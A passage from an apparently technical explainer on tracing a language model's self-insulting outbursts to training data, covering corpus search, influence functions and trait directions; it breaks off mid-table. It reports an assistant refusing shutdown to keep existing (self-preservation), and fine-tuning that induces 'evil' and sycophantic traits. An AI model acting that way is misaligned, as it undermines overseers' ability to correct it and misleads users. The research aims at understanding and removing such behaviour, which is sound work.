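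The control apologies should come from the same model, after the same tasks and rejections. *Gemma Needs Help* includes a suitable one, "I apologize for repeatedly failing to find the correct solution", as an example of a frustration score of 1 or 2. For each outburst span, the researcher picks an apology span with the same number of tokens and nearly the same P(span). Otherwise, the outbursts might match less often just because their spans were longer or their words rarer.

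Both groups must also use the same method of choosing tokens. In *Infini-gram*, Liu and colleagues found that text from greedy decoding, where the model always writes the most probable next token, had longer matches in the corpus than text from random sampling. Larger models also had slightly longer matches. If the apologies came from a different model or decoding setting, the two groups could differ for reasons unrelated to despair.

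Here is an invented example. A researcher has 200 outburst spans and 200 matching control spans. For each span, he draws one matching document at random and records whether a developer or gamer wrote it, so that a phrase with thousands of matches counts no more than a phrase with one. Developers or gamers wrote the document for 60 of the outburst spans (30%) and 54 of the control spans (27%). The gap is 3 percentage points, and its standard error is

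√(0.30 × 0.70 / 200 + 0.27 × 0.73 / 200) ≈ 0.045,

or 4.5 points. The gap is smaller than its own standard error, so the search provides no evidence that outbursts draw on developers and gamers more than ordinary apologies do. Without the control, the 30% could easily have passed for a finding.

The two groups could still differ by a fairly large amount, because the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −6 to +12 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 3 points, the researcher would need about 3,500 spans in each group. The formula also assumes that the spans are independent. If the 200 outburst spans came from only 40 outbursts, the real uncertainty would probably be larger, and it would be safer to use one span per conversation.

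The groups can be compared fairly on where the documents come from, but not on whether the writer is insulting himself. Searching for "I am an idiot" will find people who insult themselves, wherever the model learned the phrase, while searching for "I apologize for the confusion" mostly won't. The second label is still useful for discarding irrelevant hits, such as a post in which someone calls a moderator a disgrace. The labeller should not know which group a span came from.

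### Short phrases match everywhere

In *Infini-gram*, Liu and colleagues searched for passages of human writing in 360 billion tokens of the Pile, after removing documents that overlapped heavily with the passages. For the median token, the six tokens before it appeared in sequence somewhere in the corpus. OLMo 2's training data are more than 12 times as large, so even longer runs should match by chance there. A hit for "I am a disgrace" is therefore almost no evidence that the model copied a particular source.

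The context of a match can also be irrelevant. *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* gives the example of a response about Celine Dion in which "has been involved in philanthropy" matches a document about somebody else. Even a match that looks convincing may not show where the text came from. When OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, OLMoTrace matched "I'm going on an adventure" to fan fiction about hobbits. The fan fiction is a plausible source, but so is any other page that contains the phrase.

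Liu and colleagues explicitly warn against reading the retrieved documents as having caused the output. Their method still assumes that documents with overlapping text are likely to have influenced it, which is reasonable for long, unusual passages but much weaker for short ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* likewise treats OLMoTrace more as a way to find text the model may have memorised than as a way to attribute outputs to training data.

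### Imitation can leave no matching text

The opposite error is to conclude from a lack of matches that the model didn't imitate anyone. A little rewording can be enough to hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested whether OLMoTrace could find the original of a piece of code after its variables and functions had been renamed. With excerpts of 7 tokens, it did better than a competing method, because such short excerpts rarely contained a renamed word. With excerpts of more than 15 tokens, it did much worse, by 30 to 45 points on a measure of how high the true source ranks. Every new name broke a long match into short pieces that many other documents shared, so the true source no longer came first.

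These tests were preliminary and used code rather than prose, but the same problem would arise if a model turned "I'm a disgrace to this team and to every engineer on it" into "I am a disgrace to my profession". The shared words "a disgrace to" appear in a great many documents, and the search would have no basis for ranking the right one first. Exact search can therefore support the recall version of the imitation account, but it can hardly test the borrowed-style version.

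### Searching by meaning

An obvious remedy is embedding search. A neural network turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The search converts the query in the same way and returns the passages with the highest cosine similarity,

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|),

where q is the query's vector and d is a passage's. Given "I am a disgrace to my profession", it could find a post by someone who has spent twelve hours on a bug and thinks he should become a gardener. The two share no phrase that an exact search could use.

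The network has to read the whole corpus first, which takes a lot of compute for trillions of tokens. A compromise that takes less compute is to let individual words vary but require them in roughly the same order. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) does this with a suffix array and also allows small differences in length. On FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of these approximate searches finished within 278 milliseconds, and 95% of exact searches finished within 0.34 milliseconds. FineWeb-Edu is a selection of educational web pages, so it is not a promising place to look for angry posts by gamers, but the method should work on other corpora.

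Embedding search would find many more examples of the borrowed style than exact search, but it always returns a closest passage, however weak the resemblance. The researcher therefore needs a similarity threshold, and still needs the neutral apologies as a control, with the same threshold applied to them and to the outbursts. Embeddings also capture both topic and tone, so an outburst about a failed build may retrieve calm posts about failed builds. Removing the technical words from the query would reduce this.

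Embeddings may not be much better even at judging relevance. OLMoTrace compared ways of ranking retrieved documents, and human raters found BM25 about as good as neural embeddings. More importantly, embeddings measure only resemblance. A search by meaning might return ten thousand despairing passages from forums, diaries and novels without showing which ones, if any, affected the model. Outside researchers also can't run such a search on a corpus that Google keeps private.

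### How common such text is in open corpora

We know of no published count of self-deprecating text by frustrated developers or gamers in an open training corpus, though one may exist. The closest estimate we know of covers emotional text in general. In *Emotion is Not Just a Label*, Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2026) ran an emotion classifier on 10 million documents from RefinedWeb, a large web corpus. Most were neutral or happy, but a substantial minority expressed other emotions.

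This is of limited use for the imitation account. The paper's categories include sadness, anger and disgust, but they don't separate anger at oneself from anger at a compiler. The classifier also gave each document a single label, so a long technical thread with one desperate sentence would probably be labeled neutral.

Phrase counts are easy to get from infini-gram, but they alone don't measure how often people insult themselves after failing at a task. The count for "I'm such an idiot" includes song lyrics, film dialogue and people upset about unrelated mistakes, and it misses developers who expressed the same feeling in other words. A better estimate would start with a random sample from each source, such as code comments, issue trackers and gaming forums. Readers or a classifier would then mark the passages where someone insults themselves after failing at a task, giving a rate per million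 tokens for each source. OLMo's corpus is open, so anyone with enough computing power could do this. The result would also help anyone planning to remove the suspected text estimate how much there is.

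## Ranking training documents with influence functions

An influence function estimates how much each training document changed the probability of an outburst. Unlike a search for similar text, it can identify influential documents that don't resemble the outburst. The technique comes from 1970s statistics, and researchers first applied it to neural networks in 2017.

### From leaving out one document to a formula

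Suppose a researcher removes one document, z, from the corpus, retrains the model, and finds that an outburst, q, has become less likely. Then z contributed to the outburst. Testing every document in a corpus of a billion this way would take a billion training runs, so influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues derive the estimate in a few steps in *Under the Influence* (2026).

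Let L(z, θ) be the loss on document z for a model with parameters θ, and let θ* be the parameters that minimise the average loss over all n documents. Now give z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises

(1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ).

Setting ε to −1/n removes z completely. At the minimum, the gradient of the whole expression is zero:

(1/n) Σ ∇L(zᵢ, θ) + ε ∇L(z, θ) = 0.

The minimum moves as ε changes. Differentiating the equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0, shows how fast:

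H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Removing z therefore shifts the parameters by about (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*). Multiplying this shift by the query's gradient gives the change in the query's loss. The factor 1/n is the same for every document, and dropping it leaves the influence score

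I(z, q) = ∇L(q, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

A positive score means the outburst would be less likely if z had not been in the corpus. Some papers put a minus sign in front because they measure the effect of adding a document.

A model with two parameters is enough to see what the Hessian does. Let the query's gradient be (1, 2), and let the Hessian be a diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1. Document A has the gradient (4, 0) and document B has (0, 1). Without the Hessian, the score is a plain dot product:

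A: 1 × 4 + 2 × 0 = 4
B: 1 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2

With the inverse Hessian, the first term is divided by 4 and the second by 1:

A: (1 × 4)/4 + (2 × 0)/1 = 1
B: (1 × 0)/4 + (2 × 1)/1 = 2

B now ranks first, even though A has the larger gradient. A's gradient lies along the first parameter, where the loss curves steeply. The rest of the corpus tightly constrains that parameter, so removing A hardly changes it. For example, the first parameter might govern the grammar of informal English, which millions of documents constrain, and the second might govern what a writer calls himself after a failed build, which few documents constrain. The uncorrected ranking would then rank chatty posts above despairing ones.

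### Three ways to approximate the Hessian

The Hessian of a model with 7 billion parameters has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to compute or invert. Gradient similarity, TrackStar and EK-FAC each replace it with something simpler.

Gradient similarity uses the identity matrix, so it applies no correction. It requires the least compute of the methods and corresponds to the first calculation in the example.

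TrackStar, which Tyler Chang and colleagues published in 2025, estimates the curvature from the gradients. It first compresses every gradient g with a random projection, which roughly preserves dot products. It then averages the matrix g gᵀ over the training documents, does the same for the queries, and mixes the two averages. This gives less weight to directions in which most gradients are large. The standard setting reduces the weight of the 1,000 components most dominant in the queries. This suits benchmarks, where the queries share a question format that is irrelevant to the tracing. In a set of outbursts, though, the queries may also share despair, so this setting could remove part of the signal.

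K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, stays closest to the Hessian in theory. It treats each layer separately and approximates the layer's part of the matrix as

Hₗ ≈ A ⊗ S,

where A is the average of a aᵀ over the layer's inputs a, S is the average of s sᵀ over the gradients s at its outputs, and ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full matrix has 10¹² entries, while A and S have 10⁶ each. The approximation assumes that the inputs and the output gradients are independent. EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but measures the curvature along each one again. In a small comparison by Sindlinger and colleagues, the two versions produced almost the same rankings, with a correlation of at least 0.97.

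Both versions add a constant λ, known as damping, to the curvature to keep the inversion stable. In the two-parameter example, the scores become 4/(4 + λ) for A and 2/(1 + λ) for B. B leads until λ reaches 2, where they tie, and A leads after that. The choice of λ can therefore decide a close ranking, although raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 changed Sindlinger and colleagues' results by less than four percentage points.

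Many implementations also scale every gradient to length 1, which turns the dot product into a cosine. Otherwise, a few documents with very large gradients could rank first for every query. In the example, this scaling alone gives A a score of 0.45 and B 0.89, so B ranks above A even without the Hessian. Two researchers who both report using "gradient similarity" can therefore get opposite rankings if only one of them scaled the gradients.

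### Tracing a model's wish not to be shut down

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used EK-FAC on models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest model in earlier work had 300 million. One of their queries is the closest early precedent for tracing an outburst to human writing. In it, a user tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks it to consent to being shut down. The assistant refuses, saying that it enjoys "living and learning" and would prefer to continue existing.

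For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential text was a science fiction scene in which Hal, a spaceship's computer, seems lonely and pleads with the crew to stay. The second was a story about a man close to death in a desert. The top result of a separate search, limited to text that shared distinctive words with the query, was a piece by someone with several chronic illnesses. In it, the writer's body, brain, bowels and depression argue about how bad the day is. For an 810-million-parameter model, the top texts included one about Anglican bishops in the American colonies and another about an Israeli coalition government. These shared little with the query except words such as "continue" and "existing".

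Anthropic, the AI company that did the research, gives a similar example from a maths problem. The text that influenced the small model shared the word "clip" with the problem, while the text that influenced the large model explained the reasoning for a similar problem. The researchers also translated the shutdown query into Korean and Turkish and measured how much the same English texts influenced the translated versions. Influence across languages was one of the patterns that became more abstract in larger models, and shared words can hardly explain it.

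If outbursts work like the shutdown reply, an influence ranking could turn up both fiction about machines and first-person writing by people in distress. Grosse and colleagues conclude that role-playing like the shutdown reply comes from imitation rather than sophisticated planning, because examples and descriptions of similar behaviour had the most influence. The evidence is suggestive, but nobody retrained a model without those texts. Readers also identified the common theme of wanting to stay alive only after seeing the list, and the text about a man drinking wiper fluid in a desert matches a polite chatbot fairly loosely. The researchers searched only a fraction of the pretraining corpus, scored only some of the models' parameters, and left out the fine-tuning that had produced the assistant.

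They also found that influence was usually spread over many texts rather than concentrated in a few, so recall of specific sentences is unlikely to explain most of what a model writes. A training text had significant influence only when phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. If this holds for outbursts, a post that describes a failed build and ends with "I'm an idiot" should have much more influence than one that says the same things in reverse order. A researcher could test this by swapping the order in a sample of posts and comparing the influence of both versions.

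### A test where the right documents are known

Sindlinger and colleagues built a test in which they knew in advance which documents should rank highest, unlike in the shutdown example. They chose a property, such as a grammatical rule, and removed every sentence they could find that showed it. They trained one model on the whole corpus and another on what was left. Then they took only the questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, and checked whether the removed sentences received high influence scores.

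The models were small ones of the GPT-2 type, trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. Four of the properties were grammatical:

- quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars", but not "There are all cars")
- words that need a negation ("I'm not playing anymore", but not "I'm playing anymore")
- word order in questions ("Which girls ran?", but not "Which ran girls?")
- reflexive pronouns ("The boy hurt himself", but not "The boy hurt herself").

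The others were facts, such as the capital of Poland, learned either from Wikipedia or from a sample of an open collection called Common Corpus. For these, the researchers removed sentences that mentioned both entities in the fact, and sentences that mentioned only one unless that entity was too common.

The table shows the results for the largest grammar model and the two fact models. Top-10 precision is the share of the ten highest-scoring sentences that were removed sentences, and the table gives it for the best of three methods (gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC). Guessing would give 50% accuracy on grammar and close to zero on facts.

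| Property | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, property removed | Top-10 precision | BM25 keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 98.1% | 91.3% | up to 86% | worse |
| Words that need a negation | 86.0% | 54.0% | up to 51% | worse |
| Word order in questions | 58.7% | 44.5% | up to 51% | about equal |
| Reflexive pronouns | 75.0% | 49.9% | up to 30% | 100% |
| Facts, Common Corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | up to 35% | worse |
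| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | up to 26% | worse |

On average, the removed sentences scored higher than the rest of the corpus for most combinations of property, method and model size, but they appeared much less reliably at the top of the ranking. Keyword search found reflexive pronouns perfectly, probably because the right and wrong sentences differ in a single word, so searching for "himself" is enough. K-FAC was the best method for grammar and TrackStar for facts, while gradient similarity was the weakest throughout.

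Many of the apparent errors were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun, but it links a boy with "his", which could help a model choose "himself". With the Wikipedia model and K-FAC, 66% of the top ten sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two entities, and 19% mentioned both. About 22% were fragments without a finite verb, like "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute this to scaling gradients to length 1, which makes a single name count for more in a very short text. Comments by frustrated programmers and gamers are often very short, so the same bias could rank them higher for an outburst even if they had little effect on the model.

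The results for facts also give reason for caution about the experiment itself, because removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy by less than four points. Only 52 facts from Common Corpus and 261 from Wikipedia were right before removal and wrong after it. The method works only if a filter can find the property and particular documents carry it. Insulting oneself after repeated failure may not meet either condition well, since people do it in countless ways and a model could learn the habit by combining documents that each show only half of it.

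For these reasons, a top-10 list is weak evidence about where an outburst came from, but it can still be informative if only a few of its documents are the kind expected. Judging this requires comparing their share of the list with their share of the corpus. If frustrated posts made up one in a thousand documents in the corpus and three of the top ten, they would be 300 times as common in the list as in the corpus.

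*Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) reports a case that favours gradient methods more clearly and involves tone as well as content. Each method had to find 66 toxic examples in a pool of 10,000 chats, using a set of toxic examples as the query. The score was the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect and guessing would give less than 0.01. On one of the two pools, BM25 scored 0.29, an embedding search 0.54 and gradient similarity 0.63. DataInf, which approximates the inverse Hessian, scored only 0.15, so correcting for curvature can also make the ranking worse. The task still tests relevance, and a method could pass it without identifying the examples that made a model toxic.

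### Subtracting a calm admission of failure

A query that consists of one outburst sentence mixes several things: English prose, first-person writing, the programming problem and the self-insult. Documents that help with any of them can score high. Sindlinger and colleagues dealt with this by scoring each document on a correct sentence, s⁺, and subtracting its score on a matching incorrect one, s⁻:

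ΔI(z) = I(z, s⁺) − I(z, s⁻).

The subtraction made little difference to the ranking for facts, word order and quantifiers, but it was essential for reflexive pronouns and words that need a negation. The rules for both kinds of word depend on a link between separate parts of a sentence. An outburst similarly depends on a link between a failure and what follows it, so leaving out the subtraction would be unwise.

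For outbursts, s⁺ would be the outburst sentence and s⁻ a calm admission of the same failure. For the sentence in which Gemini called itself "an absolute fool", a suitable counterpart would be "I missed an error in the macro". Both sentences follow the same conversation c, with its failed attempts and error messages, and only the tokens of the sentence itself count towards the loss. The measured quantity is then

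log p(s⁺ | c) − log p(s⁻ | c),

that is, how much more likely the outburst is than the calm sentence. A document that teaches the model about macros raises both probabilities and largely cancels out. A document that makes the model more likely to insult itself does not.

The two sentences should have about the same number of tokens, because a longer sentence adds more terms to the loss. A researcher would also need many pairs, perhaps 200, from different conversations, and would rank documents by their average ΔI across the pairs. With a single pair, the top documents might rank highly just because of the word "fool".

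A third sentence, a polite apology, would help to separate the explanations. Subtracting each document's influence score for the calm admission from its score for the apology shows which documents make apologising more likely. Subtracting the apology score from the outburst score then shows which documents make an outburst more likely than just an apology. If the imitation account is right, frustrated posts should rank high in the second comparison. Customer service language should rank high in the first, whatever the cause of the outbursts.

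Some documents might make self-insults more likely everywhere, such as a collection of self-deprecating jokes. To find documents that link self-insults to failure, the researcher can score the same sentences after a conversation in which nothing went wrong, and subtract again:

ΔI(z, after failure) − ΔI(z, after success).

This last comparison is likely to be noisy because either sentence would be improbable after a success, and improbable text tends to produce large gradients.

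Translating the sentence pairs into another language, as Grosse and colleagues did with the shutdown query, would also be useful. If English posts by frustrated programmers still score high for an outburst in Korean, shared vocabulary doesn't explain the high scores. BM25 should be run on the same pairs as a baseline, since influence functions add nothing if they produce the same ranking as a keyword search.

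Unlike corpus search, influence functions don't require the model being studied to produce the outburst. The formula needs only the probability that the model assigns to a sentence, so a researcher can use Gemma's outbursts as queries for OLMo. The result would show which documents make OLMo more likely to write what Gemma wrote, but not where Gemma's behaviour came from. The query can also be something other than text, such as the model's position along a trait direction for frustration.

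### Scoring regions instead of documents

Even with a good query, the scores of individual documents vary a lot for reasons that have nothing to do with the behaviour. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, considered them too noisy to show which parts of a corpus support an ability, so they averaged them over regions. Automatic classifiers had sorted the web pages and PDFs in OLMo 3 7B's pretraining corpus into 24 topics and 24 formats, which makes 576 regions, such as questions and answers about social life. The researchers took up to 10,000 documents from each region, about 5.7 million in all, and scored them with TrackStar. The score of region k for a benchmark is the average

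s(k) = average of I(z, q) over all documents z in region k and all questions q,

which they then standardised, so that a score of +2 is two standard deviations above the mean region.

Four benchmarks supplied the queries: SocialIQA, which tests reasoning about everyday social situations, a test of science reasoning, and two tests of knowledge. SocialIQA had by far the most distinctive profile, and its scores across the 576 regions correlated at 0.22 or less with those of every other benchmark. Writing about literature and social life had a positive average influence on SocialIQA and a negative one on the other three, which depended more on technical documentation. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) quotes Chakraborty as saying that the categories with a strong influence on social reasoning were "dialogue-rich and high in social and affective language". The method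 therefore seems to pick up more than subject matter, as it would need to do to trace outbursts to training data.

The highest-scoring region is a reason for caution, however. Documents that the classifiers labelled as literature in the customer support format reached +16.0 for SocialIQA. In this scheme, customer support means troubleshooting guides for a general audience, and it is hard to say what a troubleshooting guide about literature would be. The region is also one of the smallest in the corpus, with about 34,000 documents. An average shows how much a typical document in a region matters, but the region's total contribution is closer to

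number of documents × average influence.

Comment sections about games contain 6.9 million documents, about 200 times as many. They would contribute as much in total even if their average influence were 200 times smaller. A study of outbursts should report both the average influence per document and the total.

Regions suit the imitation account because its borrowed-style version predicts small effects from many posts. A 2025 study by Laura Ruis and colleagues found a similar contrast in other abilities. As Matlin and colleagues summarise it, knowledge questions tended to rely on fewer documents, while reasoning drew on broader parts of the corpus. Ruis and colleagues attribute reasoning to procedural knowledge, or knowing how to do something. Sindlinger and colleagues report that even for facts, documents supporting the answer were among the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases. Becoming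 harsher about oneself after every failure is more like a procedure than a fact, so its sources may be even more scattered.

To adapt the method, a researcher would use the difference between an outburst and a calm admission as the query and compare regions of the corpus in matched pairs. Developer text would include question forums, comment sections and personal blogs about software development, and gamer text would include the same formats about games. Each region needs a control with the same format but a different topic, such as comment sections about sports or question forums about home repairs. If comment sections about games scored +2.0 and those about sports scored +1.9, the format would explain almost all of the score. Short stories and novels, one of the largest regions of the corpus, would test whether the model learned a despairing character from fiction.

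The regions would need two changes. Matlin and colleagues left out the separate collection of source code, about 7% of the corpus, because the classifiers were designed for web pages. This collection needs its own regions because code comments are part of the suspected text. The existing regions are also too broad. If one page in a thousand contained someone insulting himself after a failure, a sample of 10,000 pages would include only about ten such pages, which would barely affect the average. It would be better to label these pages first and compare them with unlabelled pages from the same region. This holds topic and format constant, so it tests the suspected text more fairly than any comparison between regions.

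Post-training examples need a separate ranking from pretraining documents because the loss differs from stage to stage. A preference pair that scores 0.3 has not necessarily contributed more than a forum post that scores 0.1. Matlin and colleagues, following Ruis and colleagues, took the documents' gradients from the base model and the queries' gradients from the instruct model, and attributed the results to pretraining alone. The formula also works for SFT conversations, and for preference pairs if L(z, θ) is the DPO loss on the pair.

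### Unfinished training, random seeds and group effects

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that the Hessian can be inverted. Language models usually meet neither condition, since developers stop training well before a minimum and many different parameter settings fit the data about equally well. Grosse and colleagues cite several studies in which influence functions were inaccurate for modern networks. Their answer, based on earlier work by Bae and others, is to change what the formula estimates. Instead of retraining from the beginning, they start with the finished parameters θ_f and look for the ones that minimise

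(1/n) Σ D(new output on zᵢ, old output on zᵢ) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) |θ − θ_f|²,

where D measures how far an output has moved. In words, the model fits z slightly better while its other outputs and its weights change as little as possible. This leads to the same influence formula with G + λI in place of H, where G, the Gauss-Newton matrix, is an approximation of the Hessian that never has negative curvature. G + λI can always be inverted.

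The mathematics then works for an unfinished model, but it answers a slightly different question. The imitation account is about what would have happened if the model had never seen the suspected text. The new formula estimates what a little more or less of that text would do to the model as it is now. The two could differ if frustrated posts established a habit early in training that later documents merely kept going. Using saved checkpoints is a partial remedy. TracIn, an older relative of gradient similarity, adds up

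learning rate × ∇L(q, θₜ)ᵀ ∇L(z, θₜ)

over the times t at which the model trained on z, so it takes in more of training than the final state.

A second difficulty is that two models trained on the same corpus will differ if they start from different random weights or read the documents in a different order. This difference can easily exceed the effect of removing one document. Sindlinger and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but they used only one random seed for each corpus size, so some of their precision figures might change with a different seed.

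Rankings of whole regions of the training data are probably more stable across training runs than rankings of single documents. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18 training runs of the Pythia models, whose checkpoints and data are public. Some runs differed only in their starting weights and others only in the order of the data. The paper measured how much closer each example moved the model to that run's final weights. By this measure, writing about literature was more useful early in training and writing about science and technology was more useful later, and this pattern was broadly the same in all the runs. The measure doesn't score examples against a query, such as an outburst, so it can't show that a ranking for outbursts would be equally stable. Repeating the ranking on a few small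 models with different seeds would test this directly.

Group effects are the most serious problem for the imitation account, because they can make the suspected text look harmless when it is the cause. If a thousand frustrated posts all teach the same habit, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, since the other 999 remain. Suppose, as an invented example, that the strength of the habit after k posts is

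1 − e^(−k/100),

so that it is nearly complete after a few hundred. With 1,000 posts in the corpus, the estimated influence of each is about 0.00000045. Adding up all thousand estimates gives 0.00045, although removing all the posts would lower the habit from almost 1 to 0. Averaging over regions reduces noise, but it does nothing about this error, because every estimate in the average is too small.

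A practical approach is to use influence scores to choose candidate documents and then test them as a group. Matlin and colleagues did this with machine unlearning, which trains a finished model further to make it worse at predicting chosen documents. They compared unlearning the most influential documents on a topic with unlearning random documents on the same topic. On SocialIQA, unlearning the influential documents clearly hurt performance more. There was weak evidence of the same effect for STEM knowledge and none for social science knowledge, and on science reasoning, unlearning the influential documents hurt performance slightly less. Ai2's article mentions only the SocialIQA result. A high influence score is a reason to include a group of documents in a removal experiment, but it can't replace the experiment, because only one of the four tests found a clearly larger effect from the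 influential documents.

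## Tracing a trait instead of a single sentence

A query made of one outburst tends to return documents that share its words. Under the imitation account, however, the model learned a disposition to insult itself after failing, which it could express in thousands of different sentences. Averaging over many outbursts reduces this problem. Another approach is to trace the trait itself.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the problem. The researchers fine-tuned a model on a mixture of ordinary and malicious opinions and asked it about taking revenge. Its answer recommended a black-market weapon and mentioned identity checks, privacy and speech laws in passing. When the researchers used this answer as the query, ordinary influence functions gave the most weight to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. When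 they traced an "evil" trait instead, the top groups were about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. The equivalent mistake for an outburst about a missing semicolon would be to return posts about semicolons.

### Extracting a direction for self-deprecation

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, called the token's activation. If activations for self-insults differ consistently from those for calm text, the average difference gives a trait direction. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues described such directions for traits like evil and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and called them persona vectors.

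For self-deprecation, the direction at a given layer would be

v = (1/N) Σ [a(cᵢ, sᵢ⁺) − a(cᵢ, sᵢ⁻)],

where cᵢ is a conversation in which the model has failed, sᵢ⁺ is a response that insults the model itself, sᵢ⁻ is a calm admission of the same failure, and a is the average activation over the tokens of the response. As with the paired influence queries, the shared conversation largely cancels out.

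Researchers could take the outbursts from Gemma's responses to rejection. They can't select them by frustration score alone, so they also have to check that the model is insulting itself. They should exclude repetition loops, as they should for influence queries.

Anything else that differs between the two sets also ends up in the direction. If the outbursts are longer or contain more exclamation marks, the direction will track those differences too. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, controlled for this tightly when they extracted a direction for sycophancy. Each of their 450 pairs contained a user's opinion and a question with two options, A and B, and the two versions differed only in the final letter. The sycophantic answer was A in exactly half of the pairs, so the direction couldn't simply track the letter. Researchers can't pair outbursts this closely,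 but they can at least match the two sets for length, punctuation and use of "I".

### Checking the direction on held-out text

The simplest check is to project new responses onto the direction by taking the dot product v · a. Outbursts should score higher than calm responses, ideally on a different kind of task. For example, a direction extracted from number puzzles should also separate the two in coding sessions.

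This shows that the direction separates the texts, but not that the model uses it when writing. Steering with the direction tests that:

a → a + α σ v̂,

where v̂ is v scaled to length 1, σ is the standard deviation of the projections, and α sets the strength. A positive α should make the model insult itself more, and a negative α less, without making the text incoherent.

Yang and colleagues tried this on 20 open-ended prompts. In one, a user asks the model to praise a wedding toast that compares marriage to a dishwasher. A judge model rated the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 100. At layer 15, steering with α = 3 raised the average from 23.0 to 49.5 in SmolLM3, a small open model from Hugging Face, and from 21.5 to 48.5 in Tülu 3, Ai2's post-trained version of Meta's Llama 3.1. In OLMo 3, the average rose only from 27.2 to 34.5. As a control, they steered with random directions of the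 same size, which moved each model's average by 4 points or less.

In the multiple-choice check, strong positive steering made the models lean towards "Agree", even when the user's stated view made "Disagree" the sycophantic answer. The direction evidently combined agreeing with the user and saying the word "agree", even though the answer letters were balanced. A direction for self-deprecation could similarly combine insulting oneself and using words like "failure", which also appear in calm bug reports.

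### From a direction to a ranking of documents

Concept Influence, the method that Kowal and colleagues propose, keeps the influence formula but changes the query. In place of the gradient of the outburst's loss, it uses the gradient of the trait's activation, f(x) = v · a(x):

I(z) = −∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

Here x is a test text, such as an outburst, and z, H and θ* are defined as in the influence formula. Kowal and colleagues leave out the minus sign, but including it means that a positive score indicates that training on z strengthens the trait. The formula still needs a test text, but the score now depends on how that text activates the direction rather than on how probable each of its words is.

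Two cheaper methods follow from simplifying this formula. Let J(x) be the matrix of derivatives of the activation a(x) with respect to the model's parameters, and let g(z) be the gradient of z's loss with respect to the activation on z. The chain rule gives

∇f(x) = J(x)ᵀ v and ∇L(z, θ*) = J(z)ᵀ g(z).

Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix, as gradient similarity does, leaves

I(z) ≈ −vᵀ J(x) J(z)ᵀ g(z).

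The product J(x) J(z)ᵀ describes how far a change in the parameters that shifts the activation on z also shifts it on x. Replacing this with the identity matrix as well removes the test text altogether:

I(z) ≈ −v · g(z).

The vector −g(z) points in the direction in which the activation would have to move for the model to predict z better. Projection difference, which Chen and colleagues had already proposed, estimates that movement by comparing the training response y with the response y′ that the model would write to the same prompt p:

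v · [a(p, y) − a(p, y′)].

Vector filter drops the model's own response and keeps only v · a(p, y).

Suppose two fine-tuning conversations contain self-insults that both project at 1.5. The model's own response to the first prompt would have been calm, projecting at 0.2, while its response to the second would already have been despairing, at 1.4. Vector filter gives both conversations 1.5, whereas projection difference gives them 1.3 and 0.1, which reflects that the model has much more to learn from the first.

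These simplifications are drastic. Replacing J(x) J(z)ᵀ with the identity assumes that whatever a model learns from a forum post carries over in full to an agent's failed build, which is much of what a researcher would have to show to support the imitation account. Using a difference in activations in place of a gradient is plausible but not strictly derived. Projection difference also requires a prompt and a response, which forum posts don't have, but a researcher could cut each post just after the description of the failure and let the model continue from there.

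### Removing the top-ranked data and retraining

Kowal and colleagues tested the rankings by retraining Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used four fine-tuning datasets, each half benign and half harmful. The harmful half contained extreme political opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or wrong solutions to GSM8K school maths problems. Training on such data can make a model malicious on unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned a model on each dataset, ranked the examples by their influence on a trait, removed the highest or lowest ranked, and fine-tuned again from the start. A judge model then scored the retrained model for evil or sycophancy.

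Removing the top-ranked examples substantially weakened the trait in Qwen, and training only on those examples strengthened it. Training on just the top 10–20% sometimes produced a more evil model than training on the whole dataset. With insecure code, the full dataset gave an evil score of about 1 out of 100, and a selected subset gave roughly ten times that.

Concept Influence outperformed ordinary influence functions on all four datasets for the evil trait in Qwen. The simpler methods were competitive when the harmful examples resembled the behaviour being tested, as the extreme opinions did. On the maths-mistakes dataset, vector filter sometimes failed to identify the harmful examples at all. Projection difference was the best method for sycophancy in Qwen on the opinions and medical datasets, possibly because Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic and subtracting its own answers isolated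 what was new.

The researchers also timed each method on 1,000 examples:

| Method | Seconds | Speed relative to influence functions |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 1,161 | 1 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 | about 1 |
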